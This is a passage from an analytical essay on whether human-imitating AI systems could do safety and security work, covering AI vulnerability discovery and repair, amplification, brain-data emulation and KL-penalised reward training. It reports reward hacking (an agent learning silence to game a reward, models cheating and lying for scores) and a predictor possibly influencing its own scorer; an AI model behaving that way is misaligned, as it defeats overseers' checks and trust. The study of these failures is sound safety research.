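A thousand copies are worth about ten independent researchers if the correlation is 0.1, and two if it is 0.5. Copies of a single person would presumably be near the 0.5 end of this range. Even if the copies imitate many different people, a flaw in the one network behind them could affect every copy.

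Human researchers also make related errors, but some of them stubbornly disagree with the rest. Imitators could preserve this disagreement if their developers let them. Making a model favour its most likely answer helped imitators of weak chess players avoid blunders, but it would suppress disagreement among imitators of researchers. It works like a majority vote, so a researcher who is alone in doubting a popular assumption would always be outvoted.

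AI of any kind could produce more research than people can check carefully. Chen and colleagues' agents tried far more methods than anyone could check by repeating the experiments, so each method came with a short paper. A human reviewer who has to approve a year of work every few days will miss things, even if each piece is in a familiar style. Imitators could review each other's work, but they would miss many of the same errors.

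Finally, Bowkis and colleagues expect that aligning a superintelligence may require arguments that people can't follow and so can't check for errors. An imitator is unlikely to produce such arguments, because the people it imitates couldn't. If no simpler solution exists, imitators will fail to find a solution. Bowkis and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of failure, in which people at least know that they don't have a solution and can decide not to build the next system.

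## How much defensive work could human-level systems do?

A lot of protective work is well within human ability, though aligning a superintelligence may take ideas no person could produce. People know how to repair insecure software and run vaccine trials, but there aren't enough skilled workers to do all of this work. Human-level systems could supply some of that labour. They would help less with jobs nobody knows how to do, such as recognising a rogue AI cleverer than the people looking for it. They would also help less with jobs that depend mainly on permission, such as monitoring people to stop reckless projects.

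The best evidence comes from software security, where researchers publish counts of flaws and repairs. Software security also matters directly, because insecure software is part of the "free energy" that Christiano hopes benign AI will use up before a rogue AI can.

### A record number of known flaws

Most publicly reported software flaws get an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. The security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) notes that another counter had reached 97,664 by the next morning. That is slightly more than twice the same counter's total for all of 2025.

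New vulnerability entries rose faster in 2026 than forecasters expected. In June, FIRST, an association of security teams, expected about 66,000 entries for the whole year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) total almost 72,000 by the end of September. They rose from 4,275 in January to 17,223 in November. Trivial flaws don't explain the increase, because the share of entries rated high or critical was about 48% in January and 46% in November, and was above half from June to September.

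VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase in catalogued flaws to people searching code with AI. Some of it comes from organisations adding old flaws that were already known. Many of the newly found flaws are old too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. Recording these flaws gives people a chance to repair them.

These discoveries don't seem to have required more than human ability. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. There just weren't enough elite researchers to read all the code.

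### Repairs lag behind discoveries

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations early use of its Mythos models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source flaws as of 2 November.

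| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 629 |

The reports include 3,225 that Anthropic sent without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts just 217 repairs because it includes only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) counts 4,866 flaws reported to maintainers but not yet marked fixed. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added about 4,600 entries to the ledger, while the number marked fixed rose by 15.

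Maintainers had repaired few of the reported flaws by either count, about 12% by Anthropic's and 4% by VulnCheck's. Anthropic's figure includes repairs by maintainers who never answered the report, and neither figure covers flaws that companies quietly repair in their own products. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes VulnCheck's harsh tone to its business of selling vulnerability data.

Skilled labour is short at nearly every step. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report, and that it has confirmed many it hasn't yet had the capacity to pass on. A maintainer then has to check the report, change the code without breaking anything else, and release a new version. Of 34 published reports, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 and confirmed six as minor, with nine still to assess. Help Net Security says a dip in the number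 of published flaws often means people were ill or on holiday.

Firefox shows what a well-staffed project can do. Mozilla released 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Over 100 people contributed code, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed the releases.

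A team with that output could repair the roughly 4,500 flaws still open on Anthropic's dashboard in less than 11 months. But Anthropic's reports cover 680 projects, so the average project has fewer than seven open flaws. That isn't much work for somebody who knows the code, but it is difficult to find such a person for every project. Thousands of imitators would be well suited to that role, since each could learn one project's code.

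### How well can AI write the repairs?

The US defence research agency DARPA tested fully automated repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source programs containing 63 known flaws, most planted by the organisers. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. A system earned one or two points for proving a flaw existed, and three to six for a repair that removed the flaw and kept the program working.

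The winner, Team Atlanta, earned 171 points for repairs, so it must have produced at least 29 that counted. Even if it spent its whole budget, those repairs cost an average of less than $4,700 each in computing, including finding the flaws. For all but two teams, more than 75% of the submitted repairs were correct. The rates for those two were 32% and 23%, mostly because they submitted bursts of bad repairs on a few programs.

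Reliability explained most of the difference in scores. Some systems apparently stopped working because they ran out of disk space or memory, so better routine engineering might have helped them more than cleverer repairs would have.

Team Atlanta also benefited from using eight repair agents with different designs. It stopped when any of them produced a repair that passed its checks. The repaired program had to build, no longer crash on the input that had crashed it before, and pass the project's own tests. Automatic checks like these let a weaker system make up for its mistakes by trying again, as the base models did in mathematics.

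The checks are imperfect because a change can stop one crash without fixing the underlying mistake. *PatchIsland* (2026) notes that the organisers validated the repairs by hand after the competition. If one repair in four is wrong, a maintainer has to read each one before accepting it.

All of these systems used leading language models, so their results don't show how well a pure imitator would do. It would presumably write worse code. But few jobs have better records for it to learn from. Public projects have saved decades of changes, tests and often reviewers' comments, though not what the programmers were thinking. If an imitator needed ten times as much computing, a repair could cost up to $47,000. That might be acceptable for software that hospitals and power companies depend on, but it's far too much for most volunteer projects.

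Who owns the code also seems to affect how quickly flaws get fixed. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that business customers patched 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code and proposes repairs. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that, at about the same time, only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had fixes. The businesses' flaws may have been easier to fix, but the businesses could also order their own staff to fix them.

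### Removing a whole class of flaws

Repairing flaws one at a time may never end if programmers keep adding new ones, but changing a program's design can prevent a whole class of them. Security researchers had found several ways past one of Firefox's internal barriers, all relying on the same weakness, so Mozilla changed the design to remove it. When Mozilla later used AI models to look for flaws, it saw in the logs that they had tried that route many times and failed. The defence was designed by people, and it stopped a model that Mozilla considers as capable as the best human researchers.

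Rewriting old code can have a similar effect. Much of Firefox is written in C++, a language that makes it easy to mishandle the computer's memory. Rust, a newer language, prevents most such mistakes, but Mozilla says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of C++. Google has reduced the problem in Android, its phone software, by writing new code in safer languages. It reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

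Imitators could rewrite the old code that nobody else has time for. They would have to preserve the old program's behaviour, including undocumented quirks that other software depends on. Each rewrite could also introduce new mistakes, and using Rust prevents only some kinds.

In formal verification, engineers write an exact specification of what a program should do, then prove mathematically that the code meets it. A small, well-tested program checks every step of the proof, so users don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof. This makes writing proofs an attractive job for an AI that people don't fully trust.

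Formally verifying software has taken a great deal of labour. The best-known example is seL4, the core of a small operating system. In 2009, researchers announced a proof for about 8,700 lines of its code. The proof took about 11 person-years, not counting work on the tools. Wireshark, one of the programs in DARPA's competition, has 4.9 million lines. At the same rate, verifying it would take about 6,200 person-years, or more than seven months for 10,000 imitators working at human speed. The real effort would probably be greater, because large programs have more interacting parts and the work wouldn't divide perfectly.

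Someone also has to decide what the specification should require. A proof that a medical device follows its specification is no help if the specification permits a fatal dose. As with the alignment research benchmarks that AI agents designed, the human contribution may matter most at the start, when somebody decides what would count as success.

### When a repair doesn't reach anyone

Maintainers have good reason not to accept thousands of changes from strangers. In 2024, a programmer discovered that a contributor to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, had spent about two years gaining its maintainer's trust and then deliberately hidden a weakness in the tool. An AI system imitating an honest engineer shouldn't do this, but a maintainer can't tell from a message whether such a system sent it. More reviewers would help only if the maintainer trusted them too.

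Anthropic has committed $35 million to open-source security, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), the money comes as credits. The credits presumably pay for AI use and not for maintainers' time. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

After a maintainer releases a fix, users still have to install it. The Indian Express reports that serious flaws found by Mythos take about two weeks to fix on average. If a hospital then takes 60 days to install the fix, cutting those two weeks to one day would reduce the total from 74 days to 61, only 18%.

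Delays in installing updates are becoming more dangerous, because attackers can learn of a flaw from its published repair. Google's security analysts counted 141 flaws attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. They attribute the increase to faster attacks through high-risk flaws, not to a large number of previously unknown ones (Greig, 2026, *Google*). By VulnCheck's figures, the median time from a flaw's publication to its first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

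Hospitals postpone updates partly because an update might break something. Testing updates on a copy of the hospital's systems is ordinary skilled work, so human-level systems could help with it. A system that imitates a good administrator could also decide which updates to install first, which is useful because attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws.

Some equipment will never get a security fix. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) describes a device that controls refrigeration in supermarkets. The manufacturer stopped issuing updates in March, and attackers are exploiting two of the device's flaws. Owners have to disconnect it from the internet and eventually replace it, which takes money and a technician.

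### Preparing for epidemics

Physical work usually takes up a larger share of the time in defensive projects outside software. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 on about 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. In those eleven months, Moderna had to make doses, give around 30,000 volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo, and wait for enough of them to catch the disease. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1% of the total time.

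Skilled office work could speed up some parts of a pandemic response. AI systems that imitate experienced staff could draft trial plans before an outbreak, check data for regulators as it came in, and search hospital reports for unusual illnesses. They might also prepare vaccine candidates for families of viruses that haven't yet caused a pandemic, but these would still need testing in laboratories and on volunteers. People would also have to make masks and install air filters, and governments would have to decide whether to pay for factories that sit idle in most years. A million extra administrators wouldn't remove those limits, though they might help a government that had already decided to act.

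### Attackers with stronger systems

A more basic objection is that human-level defenders will lose to attackers with stronger AI. An attacker may need to find only one flaw in everything the defenders have to protect.

A simple calculation shows what the defenders would have to achieve. Suppose a program starts with $n$ serious flaws. Defenders repair each one with probability $d$, and an attacker finds each remaining flaw with probability $a$. If these chances are independent, the attacker finds at least one flaw with probability

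$$1-\bigl(1-a(1-d)\bigr)^{n}$$

The table gives the result for a program that starts with 100 flaws.

| Share of flaws repaired | Weaker attacker ($a$ = 10%) | Stronger attacker ($a$ = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% |

An attacker ten times as good at finding flaws cancels out a tenfold reduction in the flaws the defenders miss. But an attacker can at most find every remaining flaw, so thorough enough defenders can hold out against an attacker of any ability. Removing whole classes of flaws also helps. If a rewrite eliminates 70 of the 100 flaws and defenders repair 99% of the rest, the stronger attacker's chance of getting in falls from 63% to 26%. If the attacker had to get through three independent layers like that, the chance would fall below 2%.

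The weak point is the assumption that copies find flaws independently. The flaws that defenders miss are likely to be the ones people find hardest to notice, and more copies of the same engineer won't help much with those. The share repaired could stop at 99% no matter how many copies are searching, while a stronger attacker finds the rest.

Much depends on whether software contains flaws that only a superhuman system could find. Mozilla doubts that it does, partly because Mythos Preview found none. This is weak evidence, since a model about as good as the best human researchers would probably find the same kinds of flaws they do. Mozilla also argues that Firefox is built from separate parts designed for people to reason about, and that the number of defects is finite. These are better reasons for optimism, although a person can understand every part and still miss a strange interaction between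 two of them.

Defenders are also supposed to have the advantage of acting first and seeing the source code. They can search a program before releasing it, and Mozilla plans to scan every change as programmers add it. A company can also keep its own code private. But anybody can read open-source code, and a stronger attacker may already have searched the programs people use today. Acting first helps only if users install the repairs, and Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, thinks the technology favours defenders on the condition that they do.

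The record so far doesn't test the objection directly. Some of the best-equipped defenders in 2026 have had early access to a leading model, so they weren't using weaker systems than their attackers. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google itself found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one update to its Chrome browser. A careful developer with only imitators wouldn't have that early access. Even perfect software wouldn't stop every attack, since a stronger AI could deceive an employee with legitimate access.

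Human-level defenders therefore look most useful while attackers are not much stronger than they are and while people can still understand the code. Both conditions may be temporary. Mozilla warns that as AI writes more software, programs could become too complicated for people to understand. An AI that imitates human engineers would then struggle to secure them, however many copies were running.

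## Can imitators be made stronger without losing the case for their safety?

A developer who faces stronger attackers or faster rivals will want an imitator with more than human ability. Researchers have proposed several ways to build one while still basing part of the design on a person's behaviour, but each changes something that Cohen and Hutter's safety argument relies on.

An ordinary imitator is also safe partly because it is too weak to take over the world. Making it stronger removes some of that protection, so its safety depends more on whether it still acts as a person would.

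### A prediction tool for the household

In the 2019 exchange, Dai pointed out that imitators are at a disadvantage in tasks such as tricking a particular target with a fake email. An agent with a goal can model the target directly and try out hundreds of drafts on that model, while an imitator models an employee who is herself guessing about the target. Dai suggested giving imitators general-purpose predictors, so they could check what an action would lead to before taking it. Cohen agreed, and said each household in his plan could have another computer running a prediction program trained on other things.

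If the household has a powerful tool from the start, the records include people using it, doubting it and sometimes ignoring it, and the imitator learns those habits. If developers add the tool only after training, the records won't cover the imitator's situation.

How much the tool adds depends on how people use it. A weak chess player could ask a strong program to rate every legal move, then always play the highest-rated one. She would play about as well as the program without using her own judgement. AlphaGo Zero's search worked in a similar way. An imitated engineer who asks a predictor to rate 1,000 plans and carries out the best one is doing a slower version of this search.

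The imitated engineer would presumably still refuse a plan she knew would kill people. But she may not foresee the side effects of a plan she could never have thought of herself. Questions that a person would type can still produce a plan unlike anything a person has done. This makes it harder to infer from human behaviour that the results will be acceptable, even if the imitation is perfect.

The predictor can also be dangerous by itself, because forecasts can influence events. A widely believed forecast that a bank will fail can make it fail, so training a predictor on accuracy could reward forecasts that make themselves come true. One safeguard, the counterfactual oracle, works like this:

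1. The predictor writes its forecast, and a computer draws a random number before anyone reads it.
2. In, say, one case in 100, the computer hides the forecast from everybody, waits for the real outcome, and trains the predictor on the difference.
3. In the other 99 cases, people read the forecast, and the predictor receives no training from it.

The predictor gains nothing by influencing its readers, because it is scored only on forecasts that no one reads. If it is predicting what a team of experts would answer, the experts can answer without seeing the forecast, and a simple program can measure how similar the two answers are. Cohen thought this reasonable but disliked relying on a measure of similarity, which is hard to define well. Another critic objected that the scoring program runs on a physical computer, which a capable enough predictor might be able to influence.

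Hiding forecasts also doesn't solve the problem Hubinger and colleagues raised. A predictor asked for next year's best alignment research may accurately forecast text that a hostile AI would write. Narrow tools, such as one that estimates whether a change to a program will crash it, seem safer. Wyeth would let a digital copy of a person write software tools, meaning programs that work for reasons the copy understands, rather than large learned networks. He doubts such tools would reduce the safety tax much.

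### Imitating a person who has helpers

Christiano's proposal, amplification, gives the human demonstrator copies of the imitator as assistants. Developers then train a new imitator to act as the demonstrator does with that help, and repeat the process. In principle, this could raise the imitators' abilities well past human level.

In one round on a small task, for example, a researcher has ten minutes to decide whether the conclusion of a 50-page safety report follows from its evidence. That is too little time to read the report.

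1. Developers record her answering thousands of easier ten-minute questions and train an imitator on the records.
2. They give her the report and ten copies of the imitator. She asks each copy to read five pages and list the main claims. Comparing the lists, she notices that page 12 mentions 400 tests and page 41 relies on 600, so she answers that the conclusion doesn't follow.
3. They record many sessions like this and train a new imitator to go straight from the question and the report to her final answer.
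4. In the next round, she gets ten copies of the new imitator. Each can handle a 50-page report, so she can now take on 500 pages.

The new imitator stands in for 11 ten-minute jobs, the person's own and those of her ten helpers. After two rounds it stands in for 111 jobs, and after five for 111,111, or about nine years of full-time work. Nobody has to run all those jobs, because each recorded session uses only ten copies. But the new network has to learn to do in one go what took a person and ten helpers, and it may not be able to.

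Nine years of work done in ten-minute pieces may also achieve less than one researcher would in nine years, because nobody in the arrangement spends months coming to understand a new field. If an idea only occurs to people who have done that, adding more helpers may never produce it.

Cohen's more practical complaint was that if the real person always works at the top, the developers collect no further records of people doing the jobs lower down, such as preparing a good spreadsheet for a manager. He preferred to organise imitators like a company, in which managers can reassign staff and change who reports to whom. The system would call in the real person for whichever job it would learn most from.

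Errors can accumulate too. Suppose the researcher, and any imitator trained on her unaided work, gets 1% of ten-minute jobs wrong, and any wrong answer from a helper makes the answer that relies on it wrong. If training copies the resulting answers perfectly, 10% of final answers will be wrong after one round, 67% after two, and more than 99.99% after three. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer would keep the error rate at about 2% even after five rounds. However, this calculation assumes the three copies make independent mistakes, and the mistakes of copies running on the same network often won't be independent.

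A careful person would catch some mistakes, and many wouldn't matter. A small bias is more worrying for safety. Suppose the first imitator is slightly too reassuring about risks. The researcher relies on it, so her answers become slightly too reassuring, and the next imitator learns this as her own view and may add to it. By the fifth round, the imitator is still trained to match the researcher closely, but her answers are now based mostly on work by earlier imitators. The observation that people don't cause extinction is then weaker evidence that imitating her is safe. Yudkowsky has challenged Christiano's proposal partly over what happens when the imitation isn't perfect.

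Stopping after one or two rounds would add much less ability, but it would preserve more of the safety argument, because the researcher could still check her helpers' work against the original documents.

### Brain data and a faster copy

Wyeth would rather keep one human mind and run it faster. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* explains how developers might train a copy faithful enough for this, starting with an objection from Yudkowsky. He compares a system that predicts people to an alien actress, who must be cleverer than the person she plays in order to predict what that person will do.

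Wyeth accepts the argument, which rests on the difference between acting like someone and predicting what they will do. Suppose a program behaves exactly as a researcher does, including her random choices. Running it once produces one plausible action, but imitation training needs the probability of the action she actually took. Estimating a 1% probability to within about a tenth of a percentage point takes some 10,000 runs. If the program must also match 20 of her earlier choices, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, only about one run in a million will match them all. Training may therefore favour a clever forecasting program over a plain simulation of her, and nobody knows how the forecasting program would behave in a new situation.

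The difficulty disappears when a person's next action is certain, because a single run then gives both the action and its probability. Wyeth therefore proposes giving the network recordings of the person's brain activity. From very recent recordings, the network could simply read off the decision she had just made, so the developers would make the task harder during training by supplying older and older ones. The recordings might be a tenth of a second old at first, then a second, then a minute, and the network would have to reproduce more of her thinking each time.

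Brain data could also make up for a shortage of other records. Someone who produces 10,000 tokens of text a day for ten years leaves about 37 million, roughly 1/400,000 of the 15 trillion in the earlier training example. *WBE and DRL*, on Gwern's website, describes a related approach in which researchers would show many people the same images, record their brain activity, and train a network to match it, in the hope of capturing what human brains have in common. Cohen warned that a design isn't safe just because it's inspired by the brain.

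Wyeth insists on training from scratch. A network that has learned only from one person probably won't begin much smarter than she is, which offers some protection if the other precautions fail. Starting from a large language model would take far fewer resources, but he thinks the result probably wouldn't behave as she would in new situations. When a reader described making approximate copies of people by giving a language model a very long prompt, Wyeth replied that he expected this to work even worse.

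Wyeth thinks the biggest obstacle is the influence of the person's surroundings. If a colleague walks in and says something the computer doesn't record, the network has to predict the colleague in order to predict the person's reply, so it learns to model the outside world as well as her mind. Training would need a carefully built environment in which the data include everything that affects her, and Wyeth isn't sure how hard that is to arrange.

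Wyeth is also less confident than Cohen and Hutter that imitation is safe. He suspects that imitation learning with massive neural networks isn't safe by default, and claims only that some safe method should exist. A commenter objected that researchers have struggled for years to make networks behave well in unfamiliar situations. Wyeth replied that the networks are improving, and that if the problem remains hard, developers could perhaps make it equally hard for dangerous capabilities to carry over to those situations. This is only partly reassuring, because a system might keep its skills in a new situation but lose the scruples it learned from the person it imitates.

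More computing power would make the finished copy faster, which Wyeth thinks makes a modest and safe superintelligence possible. But he admits that this almost certainly scales worse than training a huge language model with reward, so he guesses that the tax is more than a constant factor. The copy would also have to keep studying the original person to stay faithful to her goals. For it to keep learning, its developers would have to solve the problem Byrnes raised about adding a learning process that imitation doesn't control.

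### Reward with a penalty for unusual behaviour

Reward offers a much cheaper way to make an imitator stronger. Developers could limit the risk with the kind of penalty they already use to keep leading language models close to their base models. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the reward-trained system takes action $a$, and $\beta(a)$ is the probability that the imitator does. With natural logarithms, the penalty is measured in nats. If the imitator would rewrite a failing test one time in 1,000 and the trained system always does so, the penalty is $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats. An action the imitator would never take carries an infinite penalty.

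This would be good protection if the imitator were a perfect copy. But suppose a researcher never deletes her logs, and an imitator trained on limited data gives deletion a 1% chance. By the KL measure, the imitator is only 0.01 nats away from her, which makes it a very good copy. A trained system that also deletes logs 1% of the time matches the imitator exactly and so incurs no penalty, but its penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the researcher herself.

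Cohen and colleagues, including Bengio and Russell, prove that reward training can exploit such gaps on a much larger scale. They consider an ideal imitator that treats every possible program as a candidate explanation of the demonstrator's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Pick an event that is simple to describe and has never happened in the records, such as the calendar reaching 2030.
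2. Every model of the demonstrator has a twin that behaves identically until the event and then does whatever earns nearly the most reward.
3. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, $\Delta$, so it starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original model's weight. The two make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of earlier data can tell them apart.
4. When the event occurs, the imitator still assigns the twins that share of the probability. The reward-trained system can switch to their behaviour, and the penalty for everything it does afterwards totals at most about $\Delta$ bits.

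The extra length is

$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K(v\xi)+d$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $U$ is the goal, $E$ is the event and $d$ is a small constant. The remaining term involves $v$, the amount of reward the system aims for, and $\xi$, the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. Adjusting $v$ slightly can make their product simpler to compute. A goal such as "add up the rewards" needs a very short program. If $\Delta$ were 1,000 bits, the penalty would be 693 nats, which is less than a thousandth of a nat per token over a million tokens.

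More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, but the complexity of the simplest remaining one increases extraordinarily slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

This result is compatible with Cohen's view that pure imitation is probably safe. An imitator acting alone would rarely behave like one of the twins, because they have a tiny share of the probability. But reward training selects for behaviour that scores well, so it can find the twins and make their behaviour routine. The theorem matters for safety if getting nearly the most reward involves something terrible, such as seizing control of the reward, and the system is capable enough to recognise this.

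### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They had it write conversations between a teacher and a student, and trained a reward-seeking agent to choose the teacher's words. The agent's reward for each student reply was between 0 and 1, depending on how positive another program rated the reply. The agent could depart from Mixtral's own predictions by a total of either 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token conversation.

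With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave its empty reply a neutral 0.5. The first few silences used up much of the budget because Mixtral assigned them low probability, but it then began to assign silence high probability, so further silences used almost none. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more empty replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small to guarantee silence, but the agent used nearly all of it to make silence more likely and partly succeeded.

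With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that Mixtral would do only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations with a teacher looks like this. If they are right, the silence arose because Mixtral gave too much probability to a simple pattern, and the agent was further from real teachers than the penalty indicated.

They then had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it favoured the teacher with less reward training.

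| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral over the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

In longer conversations with the same total budget, silent turns were about as frequent for the 10-nat agent and more frequent for the 20-nat agent, even though the average penalty per token was smaller. Developers who monitor only that average could miss the problem.

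The experiment was small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent hadn't learned to earn much. It also doesn't show that high-scoring plans in general have short descriptions, which is an important part of the theory. Silence is simple and scores well, but its high score isn't what makes it simple. The bad behavior in the experiment was a teacher being rude, which is far less serious than a catastrophe.

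*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) offers broader evidence that reward-trained models pursue scores in ways nobody wants. It summarises lectures in which Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, argued that current methods produce models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty, but it suggests that current safeguards don't reliably keep a reward-trained model close to human standards.

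### Comparing with the most cautious model

A different measure of distance doesn't seem to help. Cohen and colleagues examined total variation distance, which adds up the differences between two sets of probabilities. It does worse, because even when the imitator is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person, the only actions that become more likely are those that earn the most reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty but measuring it from Cohen's 2022 algorithm, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of the models it keeps. If one of those models is exactly right about the demonstrator, the penalty is at least as strict as one measured from the real person. They summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

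In the earlier example of the researcher with a failing test, the lowest probability for deleting the data was zero, so a reward-trained system under any finite penalty could never delete it. The system couldn't ask a colleague either, for the same reason, although the researcher might well have done so. When no acceptable action is left, the system has to stop and ask a person.

This would preserve much of the safety argument if the right model is on the list. But nobody can run the algorithm at a useful scale, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the proposal on a language model. They also say staying close to human behaviour could limit a system's abilities, and aim for performance somewhat above human level rather than the best possible.

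Some readers of their work thought even this gave up too much. One argued that rewards can extend further than examples of behaviour. He said he could sensibly reward a system for winning at chess, arriving safely or curing malaria, even if it took steps he would never have taken. Another thought that if people know enough to extend their rewards to a new situation, they can probably also tell what behaviour would be normal there.

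The malaria example shows why developers want to use reward in training. No record of human behaviour contains a cure for malaria, and a strict penalty for departing from that behaviour might rule out the unusual steps that lead to one. But developers have to measure success somehow, and if they reward a fall in reported cases, a system could earn the reward by stopping clinics from reporting. People can judge an outcome they don't know how to produce only if they can see every part of it they care about.

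One reader also suggested comparing behaviour at several scales. A silent teacher may look only slightly odd from one token to the next, but a summary of the whole lesson would look very strange, so a penalty on unusual summaries might catch this. A clever system could presumably learn to produce normal-looking summaries too, and the reader said that somebody would have to test the idea.

### Conjecture's cognitive emulation

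All these methods leave a large neural network that nobody understands in detail. *Cognitive Emulation*, a 2023 proposal from Conjecture, an AI company led by Connor Leahy, aimed to build human-like systems from parts that people do understand. A chess program of this kind would be good at chess for the same reasons people are. Conjecture wanted to reproduce the steps of human reasoning in ordinary code or small networks, without simulating brain cells, and to keep track of every part it still didn't understand.

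People could trust a faithful digital copy of a brain because they trust the copying process, even though the copy is a black box. Conjecture instead wanted a system that its developers could understand well enough to show that it stayed within human abilities. They could then use it in place of a human worker without unpleasant surprises, and have many such systems work on alignment.

Cognitive emulation depends on engineers understanding human-level reasoning well enough to build it, rather than on Cohen and Hutter's claim that training removes inhuman behaviour. Such understanding would be excellent evidence of safety, but engineers had tried for decades to write down how people think, and networks trained on data had overtaken that work. Conjecture acknowledged that its route was slower. It compared its approach to Deep Blue, a chess computer that took much specialised human work, and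 trained networks to AlphaZero, which is simpler in some ways and much stronger.

The company withheld most technical details because it didn't want to help others race towards powerful AI, so readers had little to assess. Several asked whether the system could compete with ordinary deep learning, and one thought the project would have needed to start seven years earlier. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* asked whether it was a safer kind of AI or "just another horse entering the race". It warned that other developers would copy a successful new design, perhaps without the safety features.

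By December 2024, Conjecture was describing its work differently, applying its earlier emphasis on understanding to everyday products. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) argued that developers should treat AI as software they can understand, test and maintain. They compared current practice to a notorious database program whose engineers must run millions of tests after changing a single line, and added that AI developers have no readable code at all. That month Conjecture also published two guides to making simple games with a tool called Tactics.

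According to the biographical article *Connor Leahy*, Leahy announced in March 2026 that the Conjecture chapter was ending. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit with which he had campaigned for governments to pause the development of human-level AI. Conjecture doesn't seem to have released a working cognitive emulation, so nobody outside the company can judge how capable one would have been.
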